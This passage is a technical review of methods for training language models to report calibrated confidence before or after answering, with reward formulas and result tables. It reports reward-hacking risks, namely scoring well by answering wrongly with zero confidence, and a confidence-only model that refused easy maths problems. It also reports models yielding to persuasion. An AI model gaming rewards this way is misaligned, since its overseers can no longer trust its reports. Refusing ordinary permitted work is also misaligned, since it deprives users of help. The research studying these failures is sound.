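Few studies measure whether confidence in the original answer predicts its accuracy better or worse after a challenge. Kumaran and colleagues tracked this confidence, but mainly compared it with an ideal forecaster's confidence, not with accuracy. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) followed stated confidence through several rounds of persuasion. When the model eventually changed its answer, its confidence had started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fallen each round until the change. Falling confidence might therefore warn that a model is about to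 change its answer, but only if confidence falls less when the model keeps its answer. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, models gave in more often when they had to state their confidence along with their answer.

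## Training models to state confidence before or after answering

Most of the models described so far were not specially trained to state their confidence. A developer can train a model to do this by rewarding accurate confidence reports, but the right reward depends on whether the model reports its confidence before or after it answers.

Developers usually train models to state confidence with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a question, and a program checks the answers and assigns each attempt a reward. The developer then adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-reward ones more likely. In the ordinary version, the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so a lucky guess stated with 99% confidence earns as much as a well-founded answer.

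### A reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons, answers, discusses how uncertain it is, and then states its confidence q. The reward is

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On average, this reward equals the payoff in Fleming and colleagues' dot study, so for any given answer the model earns most by stating p, the answer's true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average, which is higher for better answers.

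The reward for a right answer is necessary. Without it, a model that states its true confidence p scores −p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0 or 1. It could therefore get a perfect score by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes a similar problem in experiments that pay people a bonus for guessing their own rank. Someone who is unlikely to come first may earn more by doing badly on purpose and guessing that they came last.

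The squared penalty also matters, because the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, could reward a model more for an answer that is certain to be wrong than for one that might be right. An answer with an even chance of being right, honestly reported with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only to answer correctly, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). Its Brier score was 0.21 instead of 0.37. Stating 62.1% confidence for every answer would score 0.235, so most of that improvement came from matching overall confidence to accuracy. AUROC was also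 higher, at 0.69 compared with 0.50. On six other sets of questions, average ECE was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 without it.

The reward improved calibration more than discussing uncertainty did. The model trained only on correctness had an ECE of 0.37, which fell to 0.34 when it was asked to discuss its uncertainty. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped the discussion.

### Eight attempts at one question

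RLCR scores each confidence report against whether that attempt was correct, which suits a report given after the answer. For a report given before the answer, the natural target is the model's success rate on the question. If the model gets five of eight attempts right, for example, the target would be 0.625.

Before answering, the model sees the same question on all eight attempts, so its best report each time is its success rate, 0.625. If each report is scored against its own attempt, 0.625 gets a penalty of 0.14 when the attempt is right and 0.39 when it is wrong, while an overconfident report of 0.9 gets only 0.01 if its attempt happens to be right. If reports are scored against the success rate instead, 0.625 always gets a penalty of 0 and 0.9 always gets 0.076.

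After answering, the model may be able to tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. The table also includes a model that reports 0.9 confidence on its five right attempts and 0.2 on its three wrong ones.

| Reports | Average penalty against each attempt | Average penalty against the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 on all eight | 0.234 | 0 |
| 0.9 on all eight | 0.310 | 0.076 |
| 0.9 on the right attempts, 0.2 on the wrong ones | 0.021 | 0.115 |

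With either target, a constant report of 0.625 scores 0.076 better than a constant report of 0.9. Training on either target therefore pushes confidence stated before the answer toward the same value on average, but the success rate does so with less noise. The targets conflict for confidence stated after the answer, because training on the success rate penalizes a model for distinguishing its right attempts from its wrong ones, and that distinction is the main thing a report after the answer can add.

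Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, prove a general version of the result for early reports. If confidence depends only on the question, using any mixture of the success rate and the attempt's result as the target leads to the same ideal report under a strictly proper scoring rule. They use an equal mixture to train reports given after the answer. In the example, the targets would be 0.81 for right attempts and 0.31 for wrong ones, so the model still learns to separate them. But the mixture pulls late reports towards the question's success rate. For an answer with a true 90% chance of being right, the average target would be 0.76.

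### Confidence in the first ten tokens

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCA, a method in which the model begins its response with a confidence level, then reasons and answers. CoCA trains the model to state a confidence level close to its success rate over a group of attempts at the same question.

They also reward the two parts of the response separately. Their training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

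advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. CoCA calculates one advantage from the confidence penalty and applies it only to the confidence tokens. It calculates another from whether the answer is correct and applies it only to the remaining tokens.

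Suppose one of the eight attempts starts with a confidence of 0.6 and ends in a wrong answer, while another starts with 0.9 and ends in a right one. With a single combined reward, the first attempt gets about 0 and the second 0.92, so training favours the worse confidence estimate. Separate rewards avoid this, because the confidence reward is higher for 0.6 than for 0.9 whichever answer follows. With a combined reward, such cases roughly cancel out over many questions, but they make it harder to learn from the small differences in the confidence penalty.

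Li and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 chat models on maths problems and tested them on maths, coding and factual questions. The table gives ECE before and after the training.

| Model | Maths, before | Maths, after | Code, before | Code, after | Facts, before | Facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 3B | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
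| 7B | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

AUROC also rose in all nine cases, from 0.52–0.63 to 0.67–0.88. A probe on the activations of a 7B model trained only on correctness had a higher AUROC on maths than CoCA (0.84 against 0.71), but it transferred badly to code, where its ECE was 0.71.

The researchers then compared CoCA with two methods that need an answer first, RLCR and majority voting. Majority voting samples many answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence level. All three methods used the 7B model.

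| Method | AUROC, maths | AUROC, code | AUROC, facts | Tokens before confidence, maths | Tokens, code | Tokens, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 9,549 | 1,996 | 1,685 |
| RLCR | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 840 | 209 | 122 |
| CoCA | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

CoCA's disadvantage on maths is probably smaller than it looks. The maths figure is an equally weighted average over four problem sets, two of which contain only 30 competition problems each. On one of these, the CoCA model got a single problem right, so its AUROC of 0.57 depended on that one answer. On one of the two larger sets, CoCA and RLCR both had an AUROC of 0.66, and on the other CoCA had 0.86 and RLCR 0.91. The comparison doesn't include ECE or Brier scores, so it shows only that, after training, confidence stated before an answer can separate right answers from wrong ones about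 as well as confidence stated afterwards. The token counts for RLCR also include the working and the answer, which a user may want anyway.

Li and colleagues also trained a model first on correctness and then on confidence alone, with no reward for right answers. Its responses became much shorter, and it began to refuse easy problems. When asked to find the x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, it stated a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more context instead of answering. The low confidence was accurate because not answering guaranteed failure.

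### Training both reports

CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues' method, trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons and answers. The target for the first report is the model's success rate over 32 attempts, and the target for the second is the result of the attempt it follows. The researchers add the rewards for both reports to the reward for a right answer.

CALIBER was compared with simplified versions of earlier methods, all trained on the same maths problems with the same algorithm. CoCA-lite states confidence before the answer and COREA-lite states it after, but both train it towards the success rate, so comparing these two best isolates the effect of timing. DCPO-lite also states confidence after the answer, but trains it towards the midpoint between the success rate and the attempt's own result. The figures are for 1,000 maths problems the models had not trained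 on.

| Version | Report scored | Target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite | Before | Success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| COREA-lite | After | Success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| RLCR | After | Own attempt | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| DCPO-lite | After | Midpoint | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | After | Own attempt | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

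Confidence reports given before the answer had slightly better ECE than those given after it with the same target, but much worse AUROC. This ECE advantage did not extend to other subjects. On expert science questions, trivia and obscure facts, COREA-lite, which reports confidence after answering, had a higher AUROC than CoCA-lite, which reports it before, in all six combinations of model and question set. COREA-lite's ECE was lower in five combinations and equal in the sixth.

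However, CoCA-lite leaves out CoCA's separate rewards, which probably exaggerates the disadvantage of reporting early. Finlay and colleagues found that early reports are hard to train with a combined reward. All attempts at a question share one target, so if the early reports vary little between attempts, their rewards barely differ, and differences in correctness dominate the combined reward. In CALIBER, the early reports narrowed to a handful of values unless the researchers first trained them alone. Late reports vary more between attempts because they follow different answers.

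Li and colleagues' own tests support this explanation. When they replaced CoCA's separate rewards with a combined one, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.50 on a large set of school maths problems, and from 0.73 to 0.50 and 0.74 to 0.53 on two sets of coding problems. The near-chance AUROC of the 30B CoCA-lite model may therefore reflect a training failure more than a limit on how well a model can predict, before it answers, whether it will be correct.

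Confidence stated after the answer can also stay too high. Wang and colleagues found that three models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model states, and they prove that the adjustment to each number is proportional to how often the model states it. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. To fix this, they first train the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale.

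### Matching the target to the timing

CALIBER had the lowest ECE on maths at both sizes, but its lead over CoCA-lite at 30B was only 0.001. RLCR had a better Brier score at that size (0.110 against 0.115) and a slightly better AUROC. CALIBER's clearest gains were at 7B, where its ECE was less than half the next best. The researchers chose the stage of training to use for each method based on ECE and AUROC on the same maths problems they report, so all of these figures may slightly overstate performance. CALIBER was 0.9 points less accurate than training on correctness alone at 7B and 1.6 points less accurate at 30B.

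Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether they had to match the timing. The early report's target became the result of its own attempt, and the late report's target became the success rate. On maths, the swap raised the 30B model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 and lowered its AUROC from 0.797 to 0.739. For the 7B model, the swap slightly improved ECE (from 0.028 to 0.024) and Brier score (from 0.130 to 0.126) but lowered AUROC (from 0.806 to 0.790). On the other three sets of questions, matched targets gave lower ECE for both models, with the largest differences around 0.1 to 0.2.

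A difference in training schedules weakens the result for the 30B model. The swapped version spent 400 steps on its first stage and 100 on its second, as did the 7B CALIBER model, but the 30B CALIBER model spent 100 on the first and 400 on the second. The clearest effect of swapping on maths therefore comes from the 30B model, whose schedule also changed. The comparison between RLCR and COREA-lite, which differ only in the target for the late report, is also inconclusive. At 30B, RLCR was better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC, while at 7B, COREA-lite was better on ECE and AUROC and equal on Brier score.

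Finlay and colleagues scored only CALIBER's late reports, so the swap can't show which target is better for early reports. They do give the early reports' average confidence on right and wrong answers, which is enough for a rough check on the maths problems.

| Model | Share right | Average early report | Average late report | Early gap, right minus wrong | Late gap, right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
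| 7B | 78% | 75% | 77% | 16 points | 29 points |
| 30B | 82% | 93% | 83% | 2 points | 22 points |

The larger model's early reports were poor. They averaged about 11 points above its accuracy, so their ECE was at least 0.11, compared with 0.022 for the late reports. They averaged 88% or 89% on each of the other three sets of questions, even the obscure facts, where the model got only 5% right. The smaller model's early reports varied more between sets, from an average of 75% on maths to about 38% on obscure facts. This may be partly because it was trained on early reports alone for 400 steps, compared with 100 for the larger model.

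### When an early question changes the answer

A model that states its confidence first has that number in its context while it works out the answer. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that this order could make the answers worse. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems, using confidence levels based on its success rate over ten attempts. The training targeted only the confidence level the model wrote, not its reasoning or answers.

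When the request for confidence came after the answer, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% and expected calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.06. When the request came before the reasoning, accuracy was lower than the untrained model's. The drop was especially large without an extra penalty to keep the model's reasoning and answers close to those it gave before training. Jang and colleagues suggest that learning to express uncertainty may make the model reason less accurately.

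It isn't entirely clear what the early request asked for. The printed template mentions the confidence score at the start but tells the model to write it after its answer. The loss might therefore come from telling the model in advance that it must give a rating, rather than from having it give one first. The loss also occurred in models that had received confidence training, so it doesn't show that asking an ordinary model early would have the same effect. Jang and colleagues separately plotted calibration with confidence given before and after the reasoning, and found the two curves broadly similar.

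Li and colleagues' 3B model trained only on correctness solved 69.0% of coding problems normally, but 34.6% when it also had to state its confidence, apparently before answering. The 7B model solved about 76% either way. The larger model may handle the extra instruction better, or the unfamiliar format may have made the smaller model's code harder to extract and check.

Training that also rewards correct answers seems to prevent most of the loss in accuracy. CoCA's accuracy was within three points of ordinary training's in eight of nine cases, though the 1.5B model lost ten points on code. The 7B CoCA-lite model was slightly more accurate than one trained only on correctness (80.1% against 78.9%), and the 30B model was slightly less accurate (82.8% against 83.3%).

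Training a model to state its confidence after answering can also reduce accuracy. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RLCR. It averaged 53.9% on five sets of maths problems, compared with 63.8% after ordinary training. Damani and colleagues had found almost no loss on maths with an older model. A drop in accuracy after confidence training therefore doesn't show that stating confidence before the answer caused it. Without such training, asking for confidence may have little effect on accuracy. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the request for confidence left accuracy unchanged, although the experiment didn't compare early requests with late ones.

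### Milliseconds before, minutes after

One way to avoid changing the answer is to estimate confidence without having the model write a number. Kale's distilled predictors do this by reading activations from before the answer. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) instead trains the model so that the probability it gives to answering now, rather than gathering more evidence, matches its chance of success.

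Ni and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the main model's activations, using attempts the main model had already made during ordinary reinforcement learning. One version reads the activations at the end of the question, and another reads them across the whole response. The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems and five sets of factual questions.

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
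|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.124 | 0.103 | 0.785 | 0.884 |
| Facts | 0.268 | 0.104 | 0.650 | 0.725 |

The late version was better on every measure, but Ni and colleagues caution that the two versions also differ in their training targets and in how the researchers collected the activations. The early version's target was the success rate, while the late version's was the success rate if the attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the example with five right attempts out of eight, the late targets average only 0.39, although 62.5% of the attempts are right. Targets this low encourage cautious estimates, which could explain some of the improvement in ECE on factual questions, where the model was right only 31% of the time.

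The difference in speed was much larger. The early estimate took 25 to 44 milliseconds on average, depending on the set of maths problems. The late one took 58 to 230 seconds, about 1,500 to 5,300 times as long, because the model had to write its whole response first. These averages come from eight problems per set, run one at a time with ordinary software. With faster software and up to 64 problems running at once, the model finished a response every 0.37 seconds, which implies an average wait of up to 24 seconds for each.
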